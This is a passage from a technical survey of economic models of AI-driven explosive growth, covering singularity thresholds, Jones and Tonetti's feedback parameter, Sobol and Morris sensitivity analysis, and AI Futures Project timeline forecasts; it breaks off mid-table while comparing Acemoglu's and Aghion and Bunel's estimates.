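That estimate is uncertain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also start from a return of about 5 for chips, but lower it to 3 if people's thinking makes up only 60% of the inputs to hardware research. They then double it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable AI models, and settle on about 4 because returns fall as researchers use up the easy discoveries. A return of 3 puts the threshold for equal automation at 18%, and a return of 6 puts it at 12%. In both cases a modest share of automation is enough, provided that the rest of the condition holds.

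### The six-year singularity

In Davidson and colleagues' main simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. The sum in this case is 1.32, well above the threshold.

The ranking differs here. Software contributes 1.00 of the 1.32, so β_S accounts for about three quarters of the sum and β_H for less than a fifth. A government that used the earlier ranking to decide what to measure would study chip research, even though the six-year forecast depends mainly on software.

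The sum falls below 1 once β_S exceeds about 1.5. In terms of the ratio λ/β, the return to software research has to be at least 0.68:

| Return to software research | β_S if λ = 1 | Sum | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.82 | Not explosive |
| 0.68 | 1.48 | 1.00 | At the threshold |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.12 | Explosive |
| 1 | 1 | 1.32 | Explosive |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.32 | Explosive |

Estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems, all of which would be high enough. They also cite a range of 0.5 to 2 for AI software after allowing for the limited computing power available for experiments, and the lower end of that range is too low. GATE's two published values for software are also on opposite sides of the threshold.

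Even if the return is high enough, AI may not do all the research. With β_S at 1 and 5% automation elsewhere, growth becomes explosive when AI does 68% of software research. If β_S is 1.25, AI has to do 84%. An error in the estimate of either f_S or β_S can therefore lead to a false prediction of explosive growth.

### Duplicated work and bottlenecks

The condition sets λ = 1, which means researchers do not duplicate each other's work. This matters less than it seems for whether growth explodes, because including λ changes each research term to λf/β, and past data mainly determine that ratio. If λ in chip research were 0.5, β_H would be 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the hardware term would not change.

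Halving both λ and β in every research sector would, however, change the timing. Growth would respond half as strongly to each increase in AI labour, so a singularity that would otherwise take six years would take about twelve from the same starting growth rates. It would take even longer after accounting for the smaller initial jump in research when AI takes over from people.

The assumption that σ between tasks equals 1 is more serious because it keeps the weight of automated tasks constant however abundant AI becomes. Suppose AI does half of the tasks in a sector, and AI labour then becomes ten times as abundant relative to human labour. At σ = 1, a further 1% of AI labour still raises the sector's output by 0.5%. At σ = 0.5 it adds only 0.09%, and at σ = 0.3 less than 0.01%, because the tasks still done by people limit output. The f in the condition shrinks in the same way, so a sum of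 1.32 can fall below 1 even if the number of tasks AI does stays the same.

Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation of further tasks advances fast enough. A task model gives an idea of the speed required. Once machines do most tasks, the machines' weight stays constant only if the share of tasks left to people shrinks at (1−σ) times the growth rate of AI labour per person. If AI labour doubles every year, that share has to halve every two years at σ = 0.5, and every 17 months at σ = 0.3. As AI labour doubles faster, automation has to speed up too. The claim about bottlenecks therefore holds only if automation keeps this pace, which is hard for tasks that need new machines, permits or customers' trust.

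Neither saving nor capital formation efficiency (ξ) appears in the threshold. ξ ranked first for growth in 2050 in the seven-parameter table, but in this model it affects only how soon growth explodes. Depreciation also matters little, because it removes a fixed share of the capital stock each year while investment relative to the stock rises without limit. Even GATE's steep adjustment costs would only delay the explosion, because the stock still grows faster whenever spending rises relative to it.

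If a chip factory has a minimum building time, such as two years however much a company pays, the loop through new chips cannot speed up indefinitely. By Ord's result, the loop then cannot produce infinite output at a finite date. Ord concludes that such singular growth is harder to achieve than recent economics-based models suggest, and draws attention to growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

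Adding up growth rates also does not fully prove that output becomes infinite. In a 2019 paper on AI and growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones made an error in such a proof for one example. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) presents a short, correct proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

### A model with gradual automation

Davidson and colleagues choose the automated shares, while Jones and Tonetti derive them from costs. Jones and Tonetti's dynamic model, from the March 2026 version of their paper, has a single stock of ideas. More ideas make machines better at every task, and firms automate a task when machines become cheaper than people. A fixed share of output funds research, so when automation raises output, research funding also rises, and the resulting ideas lead to more automation.

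The strength of this loop is

Φ = λ/(1−φ) × (θ_l + s_K θ_k/(1−s_K))

θ_l is the percentage rise in workers' productivity from 1% more ideas, and θ_k is the corresponding rise for machines. s_K is the share of income that goes to capital in the long run. Dividing it by 1−s_K adds the effect of the extra machines that higher output pays for.

A 1% rise in output eventually produces λ/(1−φ)% more ideas, and the bracket converts those ideas back into output per person. In steady growth, income per person therefore grows at Φ times the growth of total output, or g = Φ(g + n). Solving for g gives

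g = Φn/(1−Φ)

Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1, φ at −2, θ_l at 0.5 and θ_k at 4.13, and their model implies a long-run capital share of 36%. Together, these values give Φ = 0.95. With population growth of 1%, income per person eventually grows at 19% a year. It would grow at 9% if Φ were 0.90, and growth would explode if Φ were above 1. Lowering Φ from 0.95 by the standard 20% step gives growth of 3% a year, while raising it by 20% makes growth explosive, so the sensitivity elasticity does not exist.

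The distance to the threshold is more useful. This table shows how far each parameter would have to move, with the others fixed, for Φ to reach 1:

| Parameter | Baseline | Value at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Research returns (λ) | 1 | 1.05 |
| Knowledge spillovers (φ) | −2 | −1.86 |
| Effect of ideas on machines (θ_k) | 4.13 | 4.38 |
| Capital share (s_K) | 36% | 38% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.3 | 0.325 |
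| Effect of ideas on workers (θ_l) | 0.5 | 0.64 |

σ affects Φ through the capital share, which equals 1/(μ(1−σ)) in the long run. The parameter μ measures how quickly machines' productivity falls off towards the hardest tasks. The paper lists μ as 3.46 and another parameter as 3.93, but only a μ of 3.93 gives the stated capital share, so the two numbers seem to have changed places. Anyone who entered the printed value would get a capital share of 41% and a Φ of 1.13. In this model, a typing error is enough to turn steady growth into explosive growth.

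### Long-run growth and income in 2060

The long-run growth rate of 19% has little bearing on the next few decades. In the simulation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth.

A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose automation and capital keep pace with ideas as they do in the long run. Research input then rises with total output, at g + n, while ideas get harder to find at a rate that works out as g/Φ (both multiplied by λ, here 1). The difference, n + g − g/Φ, is the proportion by which the growth rate itself rises each year. At 2% growth and Φ = 0.95, that is 0.9%, so growth of 2% becomes 2.018% the next year. At Φ = 1.05 the figure is 1.1%. Continuing from 2% growth in 2020 gives:

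| Φ | Long run | Growth in 2060 | Income in 2060 compared with constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9% a year | 2.7% | +14% |
| 0.95 | 19% a year | 2.8% | +17% |
| 1.05 | Infinite output after about 240 years | 3.1% | +23% |

The full model's gain of 13% at Φ = 0.95 is somewhat smaller than the 17% in the table. Growth in 2060 changes by roughly 1% for each 1% change in Φ, whether or not the change crosses the threshold, whereas the elasticity of long-run growth at Φ = 0.95 is 20. A finance ministry planning for 2060 can therefore treat Φ as an ordinary parameter, even though it determines whether the model's growth stays steady or eventually becomes explosive.

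At exactly Φ = 1, this version also produces the kind of growth that Ord describes. The growth rate rises by 1% of itself every year and passes 5% after a century, but output never becomes infinite.

The last few tasks matter even less in the near term. Jones and Tonetti compare three cases. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth ends up close to 0.5% a year, the rate at which workers improve. In the baseline, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so economists could not tell from this century's growth statistics which path the economy is on.

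Other changes affect income sooner without changing the threshold. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti tried a one-off 25% increase in research productivity, the constant δ in the ideas equation. This increase leaves Φ unchanged but raises income in 2040 to 22% above trend, instead of 4%.

### How long an explosion takes

In a second calibration, Jones and Tonetti assume that all machines improve as fast as those in the American computer industry. Machines' productivity at a given task then rises 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers', compared with 3.6 points in the first calibration. This raises θ_k to 9.96 and Φ to 2.06. Growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. The simulation applies this pace from 2020, when actual trend growth was about 2%, so the result is better read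 as an explosion about 40 years after all machines begin to improve as fast as computers.

For a rough estimate of the delay, Jones and Tonetti use 1/((Φ−1)g), where g is initial growth. This gives 23 years for the computer calibration, much less than in their simulation. The simplified version above, which includes population growth, gives

T = (1/n) × ln(1 + nΦ/((Φ−1)g))

For the computer calibration T is 38 years, close to the simulated result.

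The formula also helps explain why the model of Davidson and colleagues reaches a singularity so much sooner, in six years. In their main case, the sum that plays the same role as Φ is 1.32. At that value, output becomes infinite after about 112 years if initial growth is 2%. If the loop starts at 50% a year, a pace more typical of AI technology than of whole economies, it takes about 8 years. This comparison is approximate because their model has several stocks of ideas. But it suggests that much of the disagreement about dates is about how fast the loop is already growing, which cannot be determined by testing the threshold alone.

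Near the date of an explosion, small revisions have large effects. Jones (2026) gives updated simulations in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a May 2026 talk. If historical patterns continue, income in 2060 is 15% above trend, close to the 13% in the March simulations. If machines everywhere improve like computers, the update raises growth in 2040 from 9.6% to 13%, and income in 2050 from 7.4 to 23.5 times its trend level.

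### Refitting the model after a change

Moving φ from −2 to −1.8 while θ_k stays at 4.13 raises Φ from 0.95 to 1.02, which is enough for explosive growth. But θ_k was chosen to fit past data, and changing φ alone spoils that fit. Research input in the model grows with output at 3% a year, so ideas grow at 3% ÷ 3, or 1%, when φ is −2, and at 3% ÷ 2.8, or 1.07%, when φ is −1.8. The measured pace of machine improvement is the same in both cases, so if ideas grew faster, each one must have improved machines by less, which means θ_k must be lower.

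Refitting therefore lowers θ_k to 3.85 and θ_l to 0.47, which brings Φ back to 0.95. The same happens with λ. Both parameters drop out when Jones and Tonetti express Φ in terms of observed data:

Φ ≈ (growth of workers' productivity + x/(1−σ)) / growth of total output

Here x is the initial automation rate, the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. With workers' productivity growing at 0.5% and output at 3%, σ and x decide whether growth explodes:

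| σ | x = 1.5% | x = 1.7% | x = 2% | x = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 2.83 |

The March baseline is σ = 0.3 and x = 1.7%. Its Φ is 0.98 in the table rather than 0.95 because the formula is an approximation. At this σ, growth becomes explosive once x exceeds 1.75%.

Nobody can measure x that precisely. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate what share of each one machines did in different years, a method they call "heroic measurement". By these estimates, people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023. If the 2023 figure were 18%, x would be 1.8% and Φ would be 1.02, while at 20%, Φ would be 0.96. The 0.5% growth in workers' productivity comes from introspection, and raising it to 0.6% would also cross the threshold.

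Successive versions of the paper have crossed the threshold. In January, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and estimated that machines' productivity at a given task grew 5 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Φ was 1.40, so growth exploded even in the baseline case. In March, with σ at 0.3 and a growth gap of 3.6 points, Φ was 0.95, but the predicted gain in income by 2060 only fell from 19% to 13%. According to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, a later version uses σ = 0.2 and an automation rate of about 2%. With those values, the formula gives a Φ of almost exactly 1.

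### When past data may mislead

Economists should refit θ_k if they are unsure what φ has been, because every candidate value has to explain the same history. If they want to know what happens when AI changes φ from now on, they should keep θ_k fixed, because that change does not have to fit past data.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks such a change is plausible. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ. A rise in φ from −2 to −1.8 would then push Φ past 1. However, the evidence so far is anecdotal, and the simplified calculation implies little difference by 2060.

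Coey also objects that the model has only one stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks in the same proportion. The model therefore cannot represent AI that mainly improves AI, or companies that direct research at whichever tasks hold back output. Both would tend to speed up growth. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment, but does not build that version of the model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

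Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice the fastest rate in Jones's simulations. The two disagree mainly about the automation rate. At 1.7% a year, the share of tasks left to people takes 79 years to fall from 19% to 5%, and at 4% it takes 33 years. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, which implies a rate several times higher than any in the table. The historical data cannot rule this out, since the series used for calibration end between 2017 and 2023.

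σ can still matter once human labour is no longer the scarce input, although the same post argues otherwise. If energy became the scarce input instead, a low σ would limit output just as much for a given supply of energy. But investment can add power stations much faster than a population can grow, so this limit would rise more quickly than one set by labour.

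## Varying all the parameters together

Changing one parameter at a time misses the effects of combinations. In GATE, for example, a low σ and immobile workers together weaken the gains from automation far more than either does alone. Global sensitivity analysis captures these effects by varying all the parameters together, and it also accounts for how uncertain each one is.

### The procedure

The modeller first gives each parameter a probability distribution, which describes how likely each value is, and decides which parameters should be correlated. A computer then draws a value for every parameter, runs the model and records the result, repeating this thousands of times in a process called Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the forecast is. Finally, the modeller works out how much of that spread comes from each parameter.

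The number of draws needed depends on the precision the modeller wants, not on the number of parameters. If growth explodes in 5% of draws, the estimated probability of explosive growth has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 draws and 0.2 points with 10,000.

Running more draws doesn't correct a badly chosen input distribution. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for an earlier model called the Full Takeoff Model, reports a simulation with 10,000 draws and a second one with a more aggressive distribution for the computing power needed to automate all tasks. The second simulation is more useful than another 10,000 draws from the first distribution would be, because it shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of distribution.

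### A calculation by hand

The long-run growth formula, g = λn/(1−φ), is simple enough to analyse without a computer. In logarithms it becomes a sum:

ln g = ln λ + ln n − ln(1−φ)

The three elasticities are 1, 1 and −1, so the parameters rank equally when varied one at a time. Suppose instead that the logarithm of each parameter is uniformly distributed over the range in the table. The variance of a uniformly distributed quantity is the square of its range's width divided by 12, and the variances of independent terms add.

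| Parameter | Range | Width in logarithms | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research returns (λ) | 0.5–1 | 0.69 | 0.040 | 21% |
| Growth of research workforce (n) | 0.5–1% | 0.69 | 0.040 | 21% |
| Diminishing returns to ideas (1−φ) | 1–3.1 | 1.13 | 0.107 | 57% |

1−φ now ranks first because its range is the widest. But λ could plausibly be as low as 0.2, the average in the meta-analysis of research returns. If its range is 0.2–1, λ accounts for 60% of the variance, 1−φ for 29% and n for 11%. This reverses the ranking without changing the model, so a published ranking means little without the ranges used to produce it.

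### Parameters that move together

The calculation treats λ and 1−φ as independent, but growth data mainly determine their ratio. A high λ is therefore plausible only together with a high 1−φ. The next table returns to the original ranges and lets the two parameters move together to different degrees:

| Correlation between ln λ and ln(1−φ) | Standard deviation of ln g | Share of n | Joint share of λ and 1−φ |
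|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 21% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 49% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 71% | 29% |

The forecast becomes more certain as the correlation between λ and 1−φ rises, because their effects partly cancel. The growth of the research workforce moves from joint last to first in the sensitivity ranking, although its own range hasn't changed.

When λ and 1−φ have a correlation of about 0.6, splitting their joint share between them no longer makes much sense, because learning the true value of λ would hardly change the best forecast of growth. A higher λ raises growth directly, but it also implies a higher expected 1−φ, which lowers growth by about as much.

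A simpler method is to draw the ratio λ/(1−φ) and λ, then calculate φ. For ideas that multiply labour, US historical data support a ratio of 0.21–0.54. With that range, the ratio accounts for 65% of the variance in long-run growth, n for 35% and λ for none. λ does matter if the outcome is growth in the first years after a jump in research effort.

Independent draws also include economies that don't fit the record. With the original ranges, about a quarter of them have a ratio above 0.54. These draws make high growth look more likely than the evidence suggests.

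### Sobol indices

Most models are not simple sums, so their parameters interact. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure a parameter's importance with and without these interactions. For an outcome Y and a parameter X_i, the first-order index is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X_i] is the average outcome when X_i is fixed and all the other parameters vary. The index is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if economists learned the true value of X_i. The parameter with the largest index is therefore the best one to measure first.

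The total index is

ST_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | X_~i]) / Var(Y)

where X_~i stands for all the parameters except X_i. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if economists knew everything except X_i. If it is close to zero, the modeller can fix that parameter at any value in its range.

In the worked example, the first-order and total indices are equal for ln g, because ln g is a sum of independent terms and so has no interactions. For g itself, with the original ranges and no correlation, the first-order indices are 0.54 for 1−φ and 0.20 each for λ and n. They add up to 0.95, and interactions account for the rest. The total indices are 0.58, 0.24 and 0.24, respectively.

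Interactions can be much stronger than this. Raimbault (2022), in *Innovation and informal knowledge exchanges between firms*, simulates employees who combine ideas, alter them at random and pick up others from nearby firms. For the quality of the best product, the probability that an idea changes has a first-order index of 0.41 and a total index of 0.75. The size of the changes has indices of 0.17 and 0.52. Each parameter has little effect when the other is very small, so using first-order indices alone would seriously underestimate the influence of both.

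To estimate the indices, a computer makes two independent sets of N draws. It then replaces one parameter's values in the first set with those from the second and reruns the model. Half the average squared change in the outcome, divided by the outcome's variance, is that parameter's total index. With k parameters, this takes N(k+2) runs.

The standard method requires independent parameters because it swaps the values of one parameter while keeping the others fixed, which would break any dependence between them. This is another reason to draw λ/(1−φ) instead of φ.

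### Cheaper screening

Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris introduced in 1991, needs far fewer runs. It changes one parameter at a time but repeats this from many starting points. From each one, the computer calculates

effect of X_i = [f(X_i + Δ) − f(X_i)] / Δ

where f is the model's result and Δ is the step, with the other parameters held fixed. The average absolute effect ranks the parameters. The standard deviation of the effects shows whether a parameter's influence depends on where the model starts. For example, with λ = 1 and n = 1%, raising φ by 0.5 adds 0.07 percentage points to growth if φ starts at −2, but 0.33 points if it starts at −0.5.

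The table compares the costs, using ten starting points for Morris screening and N = 1,024 for Sobol indices:

| Method | Runs for 6 parameters | Runs for 20 parameters | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 13 | 41 | Checking that the model responds sensibly |
| Morris screening | 70 | 210 | Finding parameters that hardly matter |
| Monte Carlo simulation | 1,000–10,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Estimating probabilities |
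| Sobol indices | 8,192 | 22,528 | Dividing the variance among parameters |

If a run takes one second, Sobol indices for 20 parameters take about six hours, so a modeller has little reason to avoid them. If a run takes ten minutes, they take 156 days on one computer, compared with 35 hours for Morris screening. In that case, the modeller can screen all 20 parameters and calculate Sobol indices only for those that matter. The modeller can also fit a simpler formula to a few hundred runs and analyse that, but this is risky near a threshold, where a smooth formula may fit badly.

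### When the variance is infinite

Explosive growth can make Sobol indices meaningless. If machines do all the research, long-run growth is λn/(1−φ−λ). With the original ranges, the divisor is positive unless λ and 1−φ both equal 1, but draws close to that case produce such high growth that the variance is infinite. The estimated variance does not converge as draws are added, because occasionally a new draw is even more extreme. About one draw in 10,000 exceeds 60% growth a year.

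The median growth rate is still informative, at about 0.5% a year, and so is the probability of growth above 5%, at about 1%. Taking logarithms also makes the variance finite here. Logarithms would not help if some draws crossed the threshold, because those draws have no long-run growth rate.

An outcome at a fixed date is often a better measure to analyse than long-run growth. In the simplified version of Jones and Tonetti's model, suppose that the strength of the feedback loop, Φ, is drawn uniformly from 0.90 to 1.05. Growth eventually explodes in a third of the draws, so average long-run growth is infinite. But income in 2060 is between 14% and 23% above trend in every draw, and a modeller can divide that spread among the parameters in the usual way.

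To study whether growth explodes, the modeller can record 1 for each run that explodes and 0 for each that doesn't, then calculate Sobol indices for this outcome. The modeller can also study the date of the explosion, but runs that never explode have no date, and leaving them out makes an explosion look closer than it is. The median date avoids this problem as long as more than half of all runs explode and the modeller counts the rest as "never".

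### The precedent in climate economics

Climate economists have dealt with similar uncertainties for longer. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) examined several models that link the economy to the climate. They estimated probability distributions for temperature, damages and the social cost of carbon (the harm done by one more tonne of emissions), given uncertainty about population, TFP and climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles).

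Uncertainty about the parameters mattered more than structural differences between the models. The two can be compared because the same few quantities are uncertain in every model. AI growth models would need a similar list of shared uncertain quantities, perhaps λ/(1−φ), σ and the pace of automation.

The result may not carry over to AI growth models. TFP is one of the uncertain inputs in the climate study, whereas many AI growth models try to explain how TFP grows, so differences in model structure could matter more for them.

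### AI and labour in China

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Governance of Technological Transition*, apply Sobol indices to AI in China's economy. They use the Lotka–Volterra equations, which originally described competing species, or predators and their prey:

dx/dt = x(a₁ + b₁₁x + b₁₂y)

dy/dt = y(a₂ + b₂₁x + b₂₂y)

Here x is AI capital, and y is physical capital in one version and labour in the other. The parameters a₁ and a₂ are the growth rates when both quantities are small. The parameters b₁₁ and b₂₂ measure how much each quantity limits its own growth. The effect of y on x is b₁₂, and the effect of x on y is b₂₁.

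Wang and Hu fitted the equations to eight years of data, from 2016 to 2023. They measured AI capital by the size of the AI market, physical capital by investment in fixed assets, and labour by total urban wages. The outcome is the equilibrium, the point at which both quantities stop changing. These are the total indices:

| Parameter | Equilibrium physical capital | Equilibrium labour |
|---|---|---|
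| Growth of AI capital (a₁) | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| AI capital's limit on itself (b₁₁) | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Effect of the other quantity on AI capital (b₁₂) | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Growth of the other quantity (a₂) | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Effect of AI capital on the other quantity (b₂₁) | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| The other quantity's limit on itself (b₂₂) | 0.54 | 0.01 |

Wang and Hu conclude that AI's parameters almost entirely determine the outcome for labour, while the outcome for physical capital also depends on capital's own saturation. They infer that training programmes and wage floors may have little long-run influence unless these policies change how AI affects labour.

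That inference relies on the paper's description of b₁₂ as the effect of AI on labour, but in the paper's equations b₁₂ is the effect of labour on AI capital. The effect of AI on labour is b₂₁, which has an index of only 0.001.

a₁ and b₁₂ dominate because AI capital stops growing in equilibrium, which requires a₁ + b₁₁x + b₁₂y to equal zero. In the labour version, b₁₁x is only about 5% of a₁, so y is close to a₁ divided by the absolute value of b₁₂. Total wages therefore settle at the level that stops AI capital from growing, and labour's own parameters have almost no effect on that level.

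The ranking of the parameters also depends on the ranges chosen. Wang and Hu describe varying every parameter by 10% in each direction. With those ranges, a₁ should account for about 52% of the variance in labour and b₁₂ for 47%, but the published first-order indices are 37% and 61%. The published values fit ranges set by the paper's 95% confidence intervals, which are about 14% either way for a₁ and 20% for b₁₂. With equal ranges, a₁ would have ranked first for labour. For physical capital, b₂₂ ranks first with either set of ranges.

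A more basic problem is that actual wages have already passed the model's long-run equilibrium. Equilibrium wages are 44.0 trillion yuan a year, slightly below the 44.7 trillion recorded in 2023, when wages were still growing by 5% a year. Sobol analysis can't reveal this problem, because every draw uses the same equations.

### Wages and labour's share of income

*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) simulates an economy in which people and machines divide up tasks while knowledge accumulates. The model includes frictions, such as the cost of generating and checking new knowledge. Tritsaris explores a wide range of parameter values rather than fitting the model to one country, and uses machine learning to find patterns in the results.

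Labour's share of output depends strongly on capital per worker, while wages rise with the stock of knowledge. Policies can therefore influence the two separately to a considerable extent. If output per worker doubles and wages rise by half, for example, workers are better off but their share of output falls by a quarter. A sensitivity analysis that reports only wages or only labour's share could miss the parameter that matters most for the other.

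Both findings are about the model, not a particular economy. In the small growth model with σ equal to 1, labour's share is always 1−α, so capital per worker has no effect on it.

### A software intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ask how fast AI would improve if it did all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed constant. They start from AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their Monte Carlo simulation varies four parameters:

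| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of more researchers on the pace of progress (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

p is λ times the weight of researchers, as opposed to computing power, in software research. r is p divided by β. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the one before. At the median values, that makes each doubling about 3% shorter than the last. If r is 3.6, each is 14% shorter, and if r is 0.4, each is 37% longer. The model also lowers r steadily to zero as software approaches its limits.

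Davidson and Houlden find a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and an 18% chance for ten years. The chances of fitting that progress into four months are 41% for three years' worth and 12% for ten. They consider the exact figures very rough.

The range for the initial speed-up almost explains the one-year results by itself. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has provided half of recent AI progress, so making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. If the pace stayed at its initial level, 60% of draws would reach that speed, and 17% would reach the 20-fold speed needed for ten years of progress in one year. Draws that slow down and draws that accelerate seem to roughly cancel out over a year.

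Acceleration matters much more for the four-month results. At a constant pace, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be 21% instead of 41%, and ten years' progress would be impossible.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. Five researchers' estimates imply a speed-up of about 10 when they were asked about it directly, and 28 when they were asked about its sources separately. A simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a lower median of 8. Centring an equally wide range on 15 would raise the constant-pace probabilities from 60% to 83% for three years and from 17% to 40% for ten.

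The median for r starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. Two adjustments raise it to 4, and three more lower it to 1.2. The last adjustment accounts for research becoming harder by 2030. Without it, the median would be 1.7, and the chance that progress initially accelerates would be 74% instead of 58%.

The distance to the limits of software is even more speculative. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the two researchers accepted that the true uncertainty is far wider than the range used in the simulation. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

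Davidson and Houlden handle the link between parameters well. They draw r and p independently and calculate β from them, because the best evidence is about r. A high p then implies a high β. If they instead drew p and β independently over the values their ranges imply, r could vary from 0.1 to 14, far beyond the range they consider plausible.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will be able to do all of a leading company's coding, and how quickly AI will improve after that. Its forecasts depend heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Some of the model's parameters come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

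At the median values, improvements in taste alone would not make progress accelerate, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. But doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, a possibility that a single run at the median values would not show.

The model deliberately links some parameters, so simulations in which coding ability improves quickly also tend to have fast improvement in research taste. Partly for this reason, 35% of the simulations with superhuman coding by 2027 accelerate faster than the project's earlier model did at its median values, compared with 17% of all simulations. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, doubts this link. If automation comes later, companies will have accumulated more computing power, which could make subsequent progress faster, so even the sign of the correlation is uncertain.

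The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that, within months, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New test results and a revised guess both contributed. Kokotajlo had assumed that automated coding required AI to complete tasks that take a person three years, and lowered this to one year after seeing an impressive new model.

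In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduced a simpler calculation based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. If uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, the time until automated coding is

T = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is uplift today, U is the uplift at which coding is fully automated, and D is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months. The other values in this table also come from the update:

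| Change | Months until automated coding |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 15 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 |

Present uplift matters most, although it is the one quantity companies could measure now. The value of 1.04 is the lowest estimate in a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which thought its estimates were too low. The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate their gains. The same surveys are also evidence for the doubling time, so u and D should not be drawn independently.

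The August forecast combines this method with two others, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three gave nearly the same date. But he chose the parameters for all three, and according to the update, existing views may have subconsciously influenced such choices. The methods' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasters would be.

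### Filtering the draws with new evidence

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their previous forecasts, published less than three months earlier, gave a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4% chance.

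The forecast uses the old distributions but includes only the simulations that match the new estimate. In these, the median date for AI that can replace the best human researchers is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the forecast later, because AI tends to improve more slowly in the simulations that fit both figures.

Filtering avoids the need to choose correlations by hand. If a high value of one parameter fits the evidence only when another is low, the remaining draws will reflect that link. Economists could do the same with λ and φ by keeping only the draws that reproduce past TFP growth.

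However, the result depends on the least reliable part of the original distributions. If fewer than 4% of 10,000 draws match the evidence, fewer than 400 remain, and they come from extreme combinations that the forecasters had thought very unlikely. The equations may also be wrong, in which case the remaining draws fit the evidence for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the parameters and the model, but reached no strong conclusions.

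The evidence used for filtering is uncertain too. METR would not be surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Repeating the filter across that range, and with wider starting distributions, would show how much the February 2027 date depends on the single figure of 1.7.

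## Comparing models that disagree in structure

Sobol indices measure the effect of uncertain parameter values within one model, so they leave out the uncertainty that comes from its equations. Two modellers can agree on every parameter and still disagree about growth, for instance because only one of their models has AI doing research.

### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, estimates the gain in TFP over ten years by multiplying four numbers: the share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks where using it pays, the saving in labour costs, and labour's share of the costs. The formula follows from Hulten's theorem, by which a small improvement in one task raises TFP by the size of the improvement times the task's share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the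 same formula and get an answer almost ten times as high:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
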